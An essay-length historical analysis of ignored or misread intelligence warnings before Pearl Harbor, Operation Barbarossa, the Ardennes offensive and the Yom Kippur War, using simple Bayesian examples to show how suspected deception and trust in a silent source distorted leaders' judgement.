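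There is a good case for putting most of the blame on Tyler's superiors. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army Board's 1944 report, collects earlier statements in which senior officials named air attack as a leading danger to Hawaii. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy had ranked air bombing first and sabotage third. After the attack, nearly all of these men said it had surprised them. The Board concluded that they had all expected an air attack, but this goes too far, because someone can rank a danger above the others and still think it improbable. Short told the Board that everything had indicated to him that Washington expected nothing worse than sabotage, and he chose the lowest of his three alert levels, which covered only sabotage and uprisings. Tyler therefore made much the same assumption as his commander when he took the aircraft to be harmless, and he had far less information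 with which to question it.

### Whether Tyler distrusted the radar

Tyler accepted that the radar had detected many aircraft north of Oahu and asked himself whose they were. Nothing in the testimony suggests that he thought the radar was wrong. Lockard did doubt the equipment, but once he had checked it he pressed the report as far as a private reasonably could. His doubts caused very little delay, since he estimated in the 1944 interview that about a minute and a half passed between the first contact and the call.

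Opana is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, although people sometimes describe it as a case of officers refusing to believe a new machine. Tyler did not overrule the radar, which could detect the aircraft but not show whether they were hostile. He judged them friendly because of a radio programme and a friend's tip. He already believed the aircraft were there, and trusting the radar more would not have helped him identify them. A list of the American flights due that morning, with their numbers and routes, would have given him a much better reason to telephone a warning.

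## Stalin in 1941 and true reports taken for deception

Unlike Tyler, Joseph Stalin had several reasons to suspect deception in the spring of 1941, when his intelligence services kept reporting that Germany was preparing to invade the Soviet Union. He concluded that many of the reports were disinformation. He suspected Britain of trying to draw him into the war and Germany of trying to frighten him into concessions. Germany invaded on 22 June, in Operation Barbarossa, and took the Soviet forces almost completely by surprise.

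Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the former CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941 of the German invasion. So many warnings could fail to persuade Stalin because a belief in deception can survive almost any number of them.

### Why more warnings did not change his mind

Suppose, with invented figures, that Stalin saw a 10% chance of a German attack that summer, a 40% chance of a deception in which someone fed him false warnings but no attack came, and a 50% chance of neither. Suppose too that a warning was nine times as likely to reach him in either of the first two cases as in the third. By Bayes' rule, one warning would raise the chance of an attack to 18% and the chance of a deception to 72%. A second would raise them to about 20% and 79%. Further warnings would hardly change either figure, and could never raise the chance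 of an attack above 20%, because each would fit a deception as well as an attack.

Beyond a certain point, only evidence that a deceiver would be unlikely to produce could have raised Stalin's confidence that Germany would attack. An officer who suspected an enemy of feeding false data to an AI warning system would face the same limit.

Stalin seems to have gone further and counted suspicious warnings as evidence against an attack. Steury writes that once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy, the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive confirmed it for him. This was a mistake, because a government that wants someone to expect an attack will warn him whether or not one is coming. He learns little from the warning, but it gives him no reason to think an attack less likely. Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war, but Germany was in fact about to invade.

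### The warnings up to May 1941

On 29 September 1940 a Soviet source in Berlin reported that Hitler planned to settle matters in the east the following spring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*, another review of Murphy's book. Hitler signed the directive for Barbarossa on 18 December. Eleven days later, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March. When Moscow asked for details, the source replied that his information came from a secret order he had not seen, and that Germany expected to defeat Britain first.

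The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov points out in *Stalin's Missed Chance* that much of this was wrong. The directive set 15 May as the date for completing preparations and called for defeating the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended. The source was right about the danger, but his mistake about Britain supported what Stalin already assumed.

On 20 March 1941, General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, submitted a survey of possible German plans. He concluded that rumours and documents about an inevitable war that spring were disinformation from British and German intelligence (Hill 2010, *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*). Six days later the Soviet mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff expected Germany to attack Ukraine in two or three months, which was correct. On 17 April an officer in Prague predicted an attack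 in the second half of June. Golikov passed that report on, and Stalin returned it with a note in red ink: "English provocation! Investigate!"

The best sources were two Germans who opposed Hitler, Arvid Harnack in the economics ministry and Harro Schulze-Boysen in the air ministry. Harnack reported at the beginning of April that Germany had decided to attack, and Schulze-Boysen confirmed it at the end of the month. Hill notes that neither could give a firm date, though both supplied many details about preparations in their own fields.

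Winston Churchill's warning was also accurate. British codebreakers had learned that Germany ordered tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland, then reversed the order when a coup in Yugoslavia upset its plans. Churchill sent this to his ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, on 3 April, and it reached Stalin more than two weeks later. To protect the codebreaking, Churchill attributed the information to a trusted agent, so Stalin could not tell how good it was. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, later asked how they could have trusted Churchill when he was interested in pushing them into a conflict with Germany. Cripps recalled that Stalin was most afraid of Germany finding out about the correspondence, according to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*

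Stalin had reason to suspect Britain. Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on 10 May, apparently hoping to negotiate peace, and British officials tried to use the flight to make Moscow more afraid of an Anglo-German settlement. Anderson (2000), reviewing Gabriel Gorodetsky's book *Grand Delusion*, calls this the best example of the deception that ran consistently through Britain's approaches to Stalin.

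Richard Sorge, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Tokyo, posed as a German journalist and got much of his information from the German embassy. On 21 May he reported that visitors from Berlin expected war at the end of the month but thought the danger might pass for that year, according to the translation in Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*. On 1 June he reported that the attack would come around 15 June, and an officer in Moscow marked the message for a list of Sorge's doubtful and misleading reports. On 20 June he reported that the German ambassador considered war inevitable, but gave no date. The telegram in which Sorge supposedly named 22 June is probably a later fabrication. Meltyukhov argues that Sorge unwittingly passed on German disinformation that his embassy sources had themselves picked up. This criticism is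 fair about the details, but Sorge's central warning that Germany would attack was correct.

Soviet officers could also see much of the build-up for themselves. On 15 April a Soviet fighter forced down a German aircraft near Rovno. Its crew blew it up, but searchers found cameras, film and scraps of a map that extended deep into Ukraine, according to *The First Days of the War*, Vasily Khristoforov's study based on Russian security archives. On 5 May Golikov counted between 103 and 107 German divisions facing the Soviet Union and said to expect more. Stalin accepted that the German army was there but disagreed with his agents about why.

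### The last three weeks

By June, at least fourteen specific dates that sources had given for an attack had passed without one, as the historian Stephen Kotkin notes in a text on the website Weapons and Warfare. This made the next date harder to believe. But some of the failed predictions may have been accurate when agents sent them. Hitler had planned to be ready by 15 May and settled on 22 June only at the end of April, after he had decided to invade Yugoslavia and Greece first. A missed date is weak evidence against a source if the attacker may have changed his plans.

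On 16 June a report based on Schulze-Boysen's information reached Moscow. The next day Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, and his superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, took it to Stalin. Stalin kept them standing and asked what kind of man the source was. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir he wrote in 1970, Fitin (2015) says he described a well-informed German who shared their politics and whom they had no reason to doubt. Stalin answered, "Disinformation! You are free to go." On his copy of the report he wrote, with an obscenity, that the man was not a source but a "disinformer".

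Fitin remembered the report as naming 22 June, but in the surviving text Schulze-Boysen said only that Germany had finished its preparations and could attack at any time. Fitin himself wavered after the meeting. He and Merkulov telegraphed Berlin for verification, and the invasion began before they had an answer.

More signs appeared over the next few days. German and Italian embassy staff were hurriedly leaving the country, and a German firm had recalled its specialists from Leningrad by 22 June, according to archive documents listed in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. On the evening of 21 June, a Soviet spy in the German embassy reported that everyone there expected war that night. A German soldier also crossed the border to warn of an attack within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. His defence minister, Semyon Timoshenko,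 said he thought the man was telling the truth and proposed a high alert on the western border. The alert order went out after midnight, with instructions not to respond to provocations, and reached many units too late.

These warnings look clearer collected together than they did at the time. Meltyukhov complains that the people who publish Soviet intelligence documents usually choose reports that later events confirmed and leave out less accurate ones. Steury similarly criticizes Murphy for counting some German troop movements in July 1940 as signs of invasion, when they may have had nothing to do with it. But Steury agrees with Murphy that the intelligence services served Stalin well.

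### The men who reported to Stalin

Stalin received most of the important warnings, but often with a reassuring comment attached. On 2 June, Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, gave him a detailed account of German deployments but added that Germany would probably attack only if it reached an agreement with Britain. Golikov also reported accurate information about the build-up alongside harmless explanations for it. Steury says that Golikov even suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions.

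Golikov got his post after the dismissal of Ivan Proskurov, who had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew* dates the dismissal to July 1940, before the warnings from Berlin and Bucharest, so the Washington Examiner is wrong to present it as Stalin's reaction to them. A firing squad shot Proskurov in October 1941, too late to influence anybody's reporting before the invasion. But intelligence officers already had reason to be afraid, because Moscow had recalled almost all its foreign station chiefs in 1938 and 1939 and had many of them imprisoned or killed. Fitin writes that he and Merkulov went to the Kremlin knowing that a displeased Stalin could put either of them in "quite an unenviable position".

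General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong could be led off to Beria. Hill cautions that Zhukov probably exaggerated how often he still disagreed with Stalin.

In June Golikov estimated that 120 to 122 of Germany's roughly 285 divisions, about 42%, faced the Soviet Union and that slightly more faced Britain. That suggested an army divided between two enemies. By Kotkin's figures, Germany had little more than 200 divisions, and 154 of them, about three quarters, faced the Soviet Union. Golikov's mistake may have been an honest error rather than a result of fear, since Soviet intelligence had overestimated German strength for years. Meltyukhov notes that at the end of 1938 it credited Germany with 7,300 tanks, more than twice as many as Germany had eight months later.

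Fear made reassurance from Stalin's subordinates almost worthless as evidence, because they had a reason to offer it whether or not an attack was coming. A warning from someone who put himself in danger by giving it deserved more weight. Stalin received such a warning from Fitin on 17 June and another on 21 June from Vladimir Dekanozov, his ambassador in Berlin, who knew the Kremlin's view but now reported that invasion was imminent. Stalin decided that British agents had fooled Dekanozov.

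### Why Stalin preferred another explanation

One explanation for Stalin's disbelief is fear and wishful thinking. The war with Finland in 1939–40 had exposed the Red Army's weaknesses, and Molotov said later that Stalin had not expected to meet the Germans as equals until 1943. But Stalin took the danger seriously enough to start moving troops west from Siberia and the Far East in late April, and by June about 170 Soviet divisions were near the western border. Hill thinks he at least considered his generals' mid-May plan to strike the German forces first. Wishful thinking could explain why he expected the war to come in a later year, but not the reason he gave himself for the German army's presence at the border.

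Gorodetsky gives more weight to Stalin's reasoning. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and it depended on Soviet grain and raw materials, so it seemed foolish for Hitler to attack before defeating Britain. Gorodetsky calls Stalin's policy "rational and level-headed". Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, objects that this hardly describes a man who had killed so many of his own officers and spies. The purges show how badly Stalin could judge people, but he could still have made a reasonable inference about Germany.

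The inference had other weaknesses. Britain had no army on the European mainland in June 1941, so the comparison with the First World War was poor. Hitler had also convinced himself that defeating the Soviet Union would leave Britain more isolated. And Germany did not need the more than one hundred divisions it had in the east to attack Britain.

The theory that Hitler was preparing an ultimatum explained the German build-up on the Soviet border. On this view, the army was there to extort territory or supplies, and Hitler would state his demands before attacking, as Stalin had done with Finland in 1939. The Germans encouraged the idea, and Joseph Goebbels's propaganda staff spread a rumour that Hitler would demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine. If an ultimatum had to come first, Stalin could safely wait for it, while a visible mobilisation might turn a bluff into a war. He would therefore have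 thought it more dangerous to respond to a false warning than to miss a true one. This fits his conduct in June better than fear or the two-front argument does alone.

It also fits the view, put forward in Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), that Germany deceived Stalin. Whaley thought the Germans succeeded by giving Stalin one clear but wrong explanation, not merely by burying the truth in contradictory reports. The historian Earl Ziemke describes how, from February, the German high command also staged sham preparations, named Shark and Harpoon, for invading Britain from France and Norway. Murphy adds two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing. The second, dated 14 May, gives Hitler's word of honour that Germany would not attack. The letters are striking evidence if genuine, but their authenticity is uncertain,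 and HistoryNet finds that Murphy's short discussion of them raises more questions than it answers.

Many British officials also expected a German ultimatum, and some still did after decoded German messages pointed to war. They had no reason to fear Stalin and did not share his hopes, so the ultimatum theory could mislead people without those pressures. By 12 June, however, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which had the decoded messages that Stalin lacked, had concluded that Hitler meant to attack. The deception and the ultimatum theory probably explain most of Stalin's error up to early June, and his fears and suspicions explain more of it in the last two weeks, when the evidence was much stronger.

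In old age, Molotov said that he and Stalin had known war was coming soon, but had ignored their intelligence because any response might have given Hitler an excuse to attack earlier. If that is true, Stalin believed the warnings and chose not to act. But Molotov had an obvious interest in saying so, and his account is hard to reconcile with Stalin's outburst to Fitin. Mallinson (2021) writes that when the invasion began, Stalin insisted that it could not be Hitler's doing and must be sabre-rattling by German generals. Steury, however, doubts that historians can ever settle the question, since it depends on what Stalin believed and not on what he said or did.

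### Telling an invasion from a bluff

More reports of German divisions could not have settled whether Hitler meant to attack or to extort concessions, because a convincing bluff also needs a large army. Reconnaissance flights were slightly better evidence of a planned attack, because the Germans needed photographs of Soviet airfields for an invasion, but the flights might also have been meant to intimidate. Beria counted 185 German aircraft crossing the border between October 1940 and 10 June 1941, nearly half of them since the start of May.

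Preparations that Germany was trying to hide, or that had no use in a bluff, were more revealing. Soviet police had caught German saboteurs with instructions to report to the nearest German unit if the army crossed the border before they got back. At the frontier, German troops were bringing up pontoon bridges and removing barbed wire. On 21 June all 25 German ships in Riga left before they had finished loading or unloading. The ships' departure might have been part of a bluff, since port officials were bound to notice it, and even a captured saboteur could have been carrying false orders. But a bluff that included all of these preparations would have been unusually elaborate.

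The best test of Stalin's theory was whether Hitler would negotiate. Someone who wants concessions has to say what they are, and the Soviet government gave Hitler several chances. On 14 June Soviet newspapers printed an official statement that Germany was keeping to the pact, and Berlin did not respond. On 18 June Molotov asked to visit Berlin, and the Germans put him off. On 21 June Soviet diplomats rang the German foreign ministry every half hour to arrange a meeting with the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had deliberately left the city. Hitler could have been making Stalin wait to get more out of him, but this became less likely as the summer campaigning season passed. Neither Britain nor a dishonest spy could have faked Berlin's refusal to talk, but Stalin did not accept it as evidence against his theory.

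Stalin did not need to be sure of an attack to take precautions. In the invented example, warnings alone could bring the chance of an attack to 20%, far above the threshold for hiding aircraft or moving them off crowded airfields. Molotov's fear of provoking Germany was a serious argument against general mobilisation in April. By mid-June the argument was much weaker, because if Hitler had already decided to attack, a provocation could bring the invasion forward by only a few days. Stalin finally let his generals start camouflaging airfields, but still refused to let troops take up combat positions.

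At about 3 a.m. on 22 June, the air force of the Baltic military district received an order to take off at once on combat missions. Half an hour later the district commander cancelled it because he suspected a German provocation, although reports were already coming in that German aircraft had crossed the border. The district lost 133 aircraft that day. Khristoforov puts total Soviet losses at 1,200 aircraft, including 900 that the Germans destroyed on the ground.

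## The Ardennes in 1944, Israel in 1973 and trust in a silent source

Stalin dismissed true warnings because he distrusted the people who gave them. People can also dismiss a true warning because a source they trust more has reported nothing. American commanders made this mistake in the Ardennes in December 1944, when they relied on decrypted German radio messages, and Israeli leaders made it in October 1973, when they relied on listening devices hidden in Egypt.

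Disbelief and overtrust occur together in such cases. Relying on the source's silence was an omission error, and it also led people to dismiss other sources' alerts. If the Americans and Israelis had trusted their best source less, they would have found the other warnings easier to believe.

Suppose, with invented figures, that prisoners and aerial photographs have led a commander to put the chance of an attack at 50%. His codebreakers detect 95% of planned attacks and never report one that isn't coming. This time they have found nothing. By Bayes' rule, their silence divides the odds of an attack by 20, so the chance falls to about 5%. But suppose there is a 40% chance that an enemy planning an attack would keep the plan off the radio. The codebreakers would then miss 43% of attacks (the 40% kept off the radio and 5% of the rest), and their silence would lower the chance only to 30%. If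 someone had switched off their receivers, the chance would stay at 50%, because they would have found nothing whether or not an attack was coming.

A source's record of accurate reports does not show how much it would miss. The German messages the Allies decrypted were genuine, but the Allies could not tell from this how much of Germany's planning went by radio.

### How Germany hid the Ardennes offensive

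On 16 December 1944 two German panzer armies, with a weaker army guarding their flank, attacked in the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg. A single American corps was holding about 85 miles of front there, roughly three times what army doctrine recommended for its divisions. Hitler wanted to reach Antwerp and destroy the Allied armies to the north. The offensive failed, but the historian Forrest Pogue said in *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk to American codebreakers, that it caused some 70,000 American casualties and delayed the Allies by four to six weeks.

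Allied commanders were used to learning a great deal about German plans from Ultra, the intelligence that codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England drew from decrypted German messages. Hitler kept the Ardennes plan out of those messages. Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, a reprint of a chapter from the US Army's official history, describes the precautions. Hitler personally chose the officers who could know about the plan, and anyone who broke secrecy faced the death penalty. Liaison officers carried information between headquarters. In the Eifel, the hills on the German side of the border, troops moved only at night, and units not already facing the Americans kept off the radio.

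The Germans also gave the Allies a harmless explanation for the preparations they could not hide. They let the Allies see tanks gathering further north, near Cologne, as if to meet the expected American advance to the Rhine. They also invented an army of ten divisions there. German field commanders believed this story until the last hours, so a genuine decrypted message or an honest captured officer could still support the deception.

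### What Koch and Dickson wrote

The Allies had plenty of other evidence. Pogue had an assistant collate the reports of every American intelligence section from September to the day of the attack, and was astonished at how good a picture they gave. Prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft had all contributed. According to the website Ghost Bombers, decrypted messages from October also revealed that the Luftwaffe was preparing for a "special operation", and on 29 October an RAF intelligence officer reported that western Germany had enough suitable airfields for 1,100 fighters. He did not say what the operation might be.

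Colonel Oscar Koch, the intelligence chief of George Patton's Third Army, was particularly worried by the railways. His army was south of the Ardennes, but he had aircraft photograph railway yards deep inside Germany at night. On several days in November, they found more traffic than ever before. He also knew that only five of the fifteen tank divisions in western Germany were in contact with Allied troops. On 9 December he told Patton that the Germans could attack north of Third Army with a two-to-one advantage. Patton kept preparing his own offensive but ordered outline plans for meeting an attack from the north.

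Quinn (2013), in *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944*, gives Koch too much credit by saying he predicted the battle. According to *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of Pogue's 1954 official history, by 13 December Third Army expected the German armour to attack between Aachen and Düren, well north of the Ardennes. But Patton did not need an exact forecast. A few staff officers could draw up plans with little effort, so even a modest chance of attack justified the work. When the attack came, he was able to prepare quickly to move six divisions north.

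First Army held the Ardennes, and on 10 December its intelligence chief, Colonel Monk Dickson, warned that the Germans were preparing an "all-out counterattack with armor". He noted that prisoners were in unusually good spirits and that a captured order had called for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect". But he expected the attack to come after the Americans had crossed the river Roer, on a stretch of front whose southern end was slightly north of the Ardennes. He had seen signs of tank divisions near Bitburg, opposite the Ardennes, yet he repeated the standard view that the Germans used this quiet sector to give new divisions some experience before sending them elsewhere.

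By 15 December Dickson had more evidence. A German woman had reported troops and bridging equipment massing near Bitburg, and many prisoners were talking of an attack between the 17th and the 25th. He now thought the Germans might launch a limited offensive to give their civilians a Christmas victory. When the corps in the Ardennes reported that new troops had probably arrived opposite one of its divisions, First Army commented that they were very likely relieving others.

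Dickson later claimed that he had expected the attack by the 17th at the latest. His commander, Courtney Hodges, suggested that Pogue ask him where he had been when it came. Dickson had been on leave in Paris, which casts some doubt on his claim, although by some accounts his superiors had told him to go. His written warnings are better evidence. They were good about whether the Germans would attack and fairly good about when, but a general who relied on them would have reinforced the wrong place.

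### How commanders read Ultra's silence

Pogue thinks officers explained away the evidence because they believed Ultra would have revealed an imminent attack. When German units moved into the Ardennes, American officers assumed that others were moving out. They read strict German orders to save petrol as a sign that Germany was running out, when it was saving fuel for the offensive. They thought a new panzer army was a reserve to be used against their own advance. Each explanation was plausible, and Ultra contained no plain statement of the plan to contradict it.

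Omar Bradley, who commanded the American armies in the area, agreed. After the British and Americans disclosed Ultra in the 1970s, he wrote that it had become "virtually infallible" to his intelligence staff, and that they had apparently never considered that Germany might prepare an attack in complete radio silence. This explanation was convenient for Bradley. His earlier explanations were that he had taken a calculated gamble and that his opponent was insane.

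Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, rejects Bradley's account. Decrypts made little sense by themselves, so intelligence staffs had to combine them with other sources, and Bradley took part in daily discussions of what they meant. Ultra was also still producing intelligence. Bletchley sent more than 11,000 signals to commanders in the field between October 1944 and the end of January 1945, about half of them concerning the western front.

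Van Doren shows that officers did not read Ultra in isolation, but they could still have been reassured by the absence of any message about the German plan. The steady supply of other signals may even have strengthened that reassurance. People wonder what has happened to a source that stops completely, but 40 or 50 messages a day could give the impression that Ultra was working normally.

Van Doren's own evidence shows how Ultra could influence the reading of other intelligence. At Bradley's headquarters, the officer who tracked German units saw Ultra and used it to guide his interpretation of other sources and to stop reports that contradicted it. Koch barred his equivalent officer from seeing Ultra, had him work out the German positions from everything else, and only then compared the results. This kept the two kinds of evidence separate, so the officer could not dismiss a train full of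 tanks on the ground that Ultra had given no sign of an attack. The procedure may not be why Koch was more alert, since Third Army also had an exposed flank to worry about.

Some officers seem to have known at the time that Ultra had become less useful. After the war Bradley's intelligence chief, Edwin Sibert, complained to Pogue that he could not be held responsible for the failure because he had stopped receiving certain information. Pogue was not persuaded, since Sibert's staff had the other evidence. If Sibert noticed the gap before the attack, his excuse is even weaker, because he had less reason to find the silence reassuring.

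The people at Bletchley may have seen more than they passed on. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed a section there, reportedly said later that rail traffic and other signs had made his colleagues suspicious, but that they thought drawing broad conclusions was the job of Dwight Eisenhower's intelligence staff. Within two weeks of the attack, Bletchley's staff wrote a 27-page report on their apparent failure to predict it, which is now in the National Archives in London.

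Ultra's silence was only part of the explanation. Montgomery's intelligence officer thought Hitler would attempt a surprise before Christmas if he were in charge, but believed that the cautious Field Marshal von Rundstedt was in charge instead. His next report began "How wrong I was". Many officers also thought that Germany was nearly beaten. Nobody had been reading Sibert's reports, so he had asked a well-known writer to make them more exciting, which was partly why his last summary before the attack was especially cheerful.

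Bradley also thought a German attack would do little harm. In November he had told Eisenhower's chief of staff that he would welcome one, because it was easier to kill Germans in the open. He wrote later that only an "unequivocal indication" of an attack in the Ardennes could have made him call off his winter offensive. That was a defensible threshold for cancelling a major offensive but far too high for smaller precautions, such as keeping the local reserve in place. On 13 December First Army lent half of the armoured division behind the Ardennes front to another corps.

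Pogue mentions that the Allies were better prepared for a German attack near Colmar at the end of December, when they had some Ultra. The contrast with the Ardennes fits his view that they had come to depend on Ultra, but they had also just learned in the Ardennes that Germany could still attack.

### The Israeli "concept"

Israel's dependence on one kind of warning was more deliberate. About three quarters of its army were reservists with civilian jobs. It could not keep them mobilised for long, so its defence plans assumed that military intelligence would give at least 48 hours' notice of a war. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Military intelligence did not warn of war until about 4.30 that morning, and it predicted that the war would start at six in the evening. The war killed 2,656 Israelis.

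After the war, an official inquiry under the chief justice, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence had stuck to a theory that its officers called "the concept". It had two premises:

- Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel, and especially at its airfields. In practice this meant waiting for long-range aircraft and Scud missiles.
- Syria would not launch a major attack unless Egypt did so at the same time.

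Egypt did not yet seem to have the weapons it needed, so the officers concluded that neither country would attack soon.

The theory was originally based on good intelligence. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) traces it to discussions and documents that an Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, had passed to Israel. But by autumn 1973 the first premise no longer held. Scuds had reached Egypt early that summer, and Israeli analysts wrongly decided, after some argument, that the Egyptian army could not yet use them. More importantly, President Anwar Sadat no longer intended to wait for more aircraft. He planned to fight a limited war to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal, where Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could protect his troops, and then to bargain.

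The second premise, that Syria would not attack without Egypt, was still true, which made the error worse. Officers watching Syrian tanks gather could reassure themselves that Egypt was only holding an exercise, so Syria would not attack. Once Sadat had changed his mind, the same premise should have alarmed them, because both armies were preparing at the same time, as a joint attack would require.

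### The warnings of September and October

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in "pre-jump positions" (Oren, 2022, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*). His information came from a senior Syrian officer who did not know when the attack would begin. When Meir asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, Hussein said he thought the two countries would cooperate. He was right on both points, but the Syrian positions alone could also have been defensive, and Israeli intelligence interpreted them that way.

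Egypt began a large exercise on 1 October. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov was a young intelligence officer at Southern Command, which faced Egypt. That day he wrote a paper suggesting that the exercise might be cover for real preparations, and he wrote a second paper two days later. His superior, David Gedalia, accepted headquarters' view and did not send the papers on. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

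Several of the officers who took the danger most seriously worked at the regional commands or in the navy and did not see the most secret material. Although they had less information than headquarters, they could not draw reassurance from the source's silence.

Major-General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later told the commission that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking, so an analyst seeing the same thing for a fourth time would naturally treat it as an exercise. This was reasonable up to a point, because three build-ups without an attack had made another one weak evidence of war. But an enemy who wanted to lull Israel could have arranged the sequence.

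Other evidence was much harder to explain as an exercise. On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began hurriedly flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Zeira called this the most serious sign and admitted that he could not explain it, but he still did not expect an attack. His department continued to describe the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low".

Marwan was the source who finally changed most minds. He was the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and had become an aide to Sadat. He warned of war on 1 October and again on the night of the 5th, when he met Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London. Israel's leaders had been receiving other warnings for at least ten days by then, but they waited for a message from a spy they particularly trusted before they acted. Another good source was supposed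 to be listening in Egypt.

### The special means of collection

Israeli officials called the listening devices "the special means of collection", and much about them is still secret. The fullest account, Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, cites the American journalist Howard Blum's description of battery-powered devices attached to telephone and cable lines buried outside Cairo. Israeli operators could reportedly activate the devices with a signal and hear both phone calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. But the batteries did not last long, and replacing them would have meant sending commandos deep into Egypt.

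Officials who knew of the devices called them Israel's "insurance policy". In 1972 Yoel Ben Porat, the commander of the signals intelligence unit, promised Meir that the devices would give enough warning of a war. They seemed to prove their worth in May 1973, when Egyptian activity alarmed Israel and the devices indicated that it was only an exercise. The devices were switched on then, so Israeli leaders were right to be reassured.

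That summer Egypt found some Israeli equipment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which summarises an article by the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, describes it as one of the special devices, while Israel Hayom says it had no direct connection with them. After the discovery, Israel used the devices only occasionally, and only Zeira could authorise their use.

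Zeira's subordinates wanted the devices on. Menachem Digli, who ran intelligence collection, testified that he had asked Zeira to turn them on two or three times a day from the Sunday before the war until the Thursday, according to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Zeira refused, partly because Egypt might discover the devices and partly because he was sure there would be no war. Digli did not think war was imminent either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to justify using every available source.

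His reasoning was circular. He told the commission that the devices were his own insurance in case his analysts were wrong, because they would show whether the concept still held. But he would not switch them on while he believed the analysts, so he could learn from them that the concept was wrong only if he already doubted it enough to use them.

Zeira's superiors thought the devices were already in use. On the morning of Friday 5 October, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Ben Porat recalled that the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, said he had twice asked Zeira that week whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. Elazar testified that he learned the truth only after the war. When the commission told Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, that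 the devices had not been on all the time, he said he was shocked.

For most of the week, Israel's leaders took comfort from the silence of devices that could not have detected anything. As in the earlier example, the receivers were off, so their silence should not have changed the leaders' estimate of the chance of war, based on other evidence. Elazar reportedly said that the false assurance confused him even more because he knew what the devices could do. His confidence in them was ordinary overtrust, but his mistaken belief that they were working was largely Zeira's fault. When the commission asked Zeira why he had not consulted his superiors, he answered that it was not in his nature to pass decisions upward.

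Witnesses disagree about when the devices were on in the final two days before the war. Digli told the commission that they first came on at midnight on Friday, fourteen hours before the war. Yossi Langotsky, whose unit operated them, says that Zeira approved a brief technical check on Thursday night and wanted it finished by six on Friday morning. Zeira says he has a document proving that they ran until eleven that morning and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him, citing a telegram that listed the lines and the little information obtained. Bar-Joseph thinks there was only a check, but that a malfunction left one device running for several more hours, which may explain part of the disagreement.

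### Who disbelieved the warnings

The Agranat Commission placed most of the blame on Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev. It gave three reasons for the failure: their stubborn attachment to the concept, Zeira's groundless promise that he could always give enough warning, and their misreading of the many reports that arrived just before the war. It also criticised Zeira for "exaggerated caution" in not using additional measures that might have produced important information. It also recommended removing Elazar, because the evidence he already had at the start of that week should have led him to propose calling up some reserves. It cleared Dayan and Meir of direct responsibility.

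The promise of warning had weakened Israel's defence planning long before October. The commission found that the army had relied so completely on being warned that it had no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to stop an all-out attack on both fronts. Leaders who trust a source of warning too much may therefore have fewer defences ready when it fails.

Amir Oren, an Israeli military journalist, thinks the commission protected the politicians. He argues that about 36 hours before the war, Meir, Dayan and Elazar stopped relying on the "low probability" estimate and began to treat war as a real possibility. They still did not call up the reserves, because an election was three weeks away and they were confident the regular army could hold off any attack. If Oren is right, by Friday the leaders' main error had changed from disbelieving the warning to underestimating the harm of being unprepared.

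A meeting at 8.05 on the morning of the war is a partial test, because everyone there had heard Marwan's warning. The Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission -Yom Kippur War* (2010) translates part of the minutes. Elazar called the message authentic and asked for 200,000 reservists at once. Dayan wanted only 50,000 to 60,000, partly because a larger call-up might look like starting a war. Zeira agreed that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack but still doubted that Sadat would. Meir sided with Elazar.

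The minutes suggest that the three men had different reasons for not acting sooner. Zeira disbelieved the warnings almost to the end. Elazar asked for a large mobilisation as soon as he was convinced, so a believable warning two days earlier would probably have changed what he did. Dayan resisted a full mobilisation even with an attack expected that day, so Oren's account fits him best, and an earlier warning might have had less effect on him.

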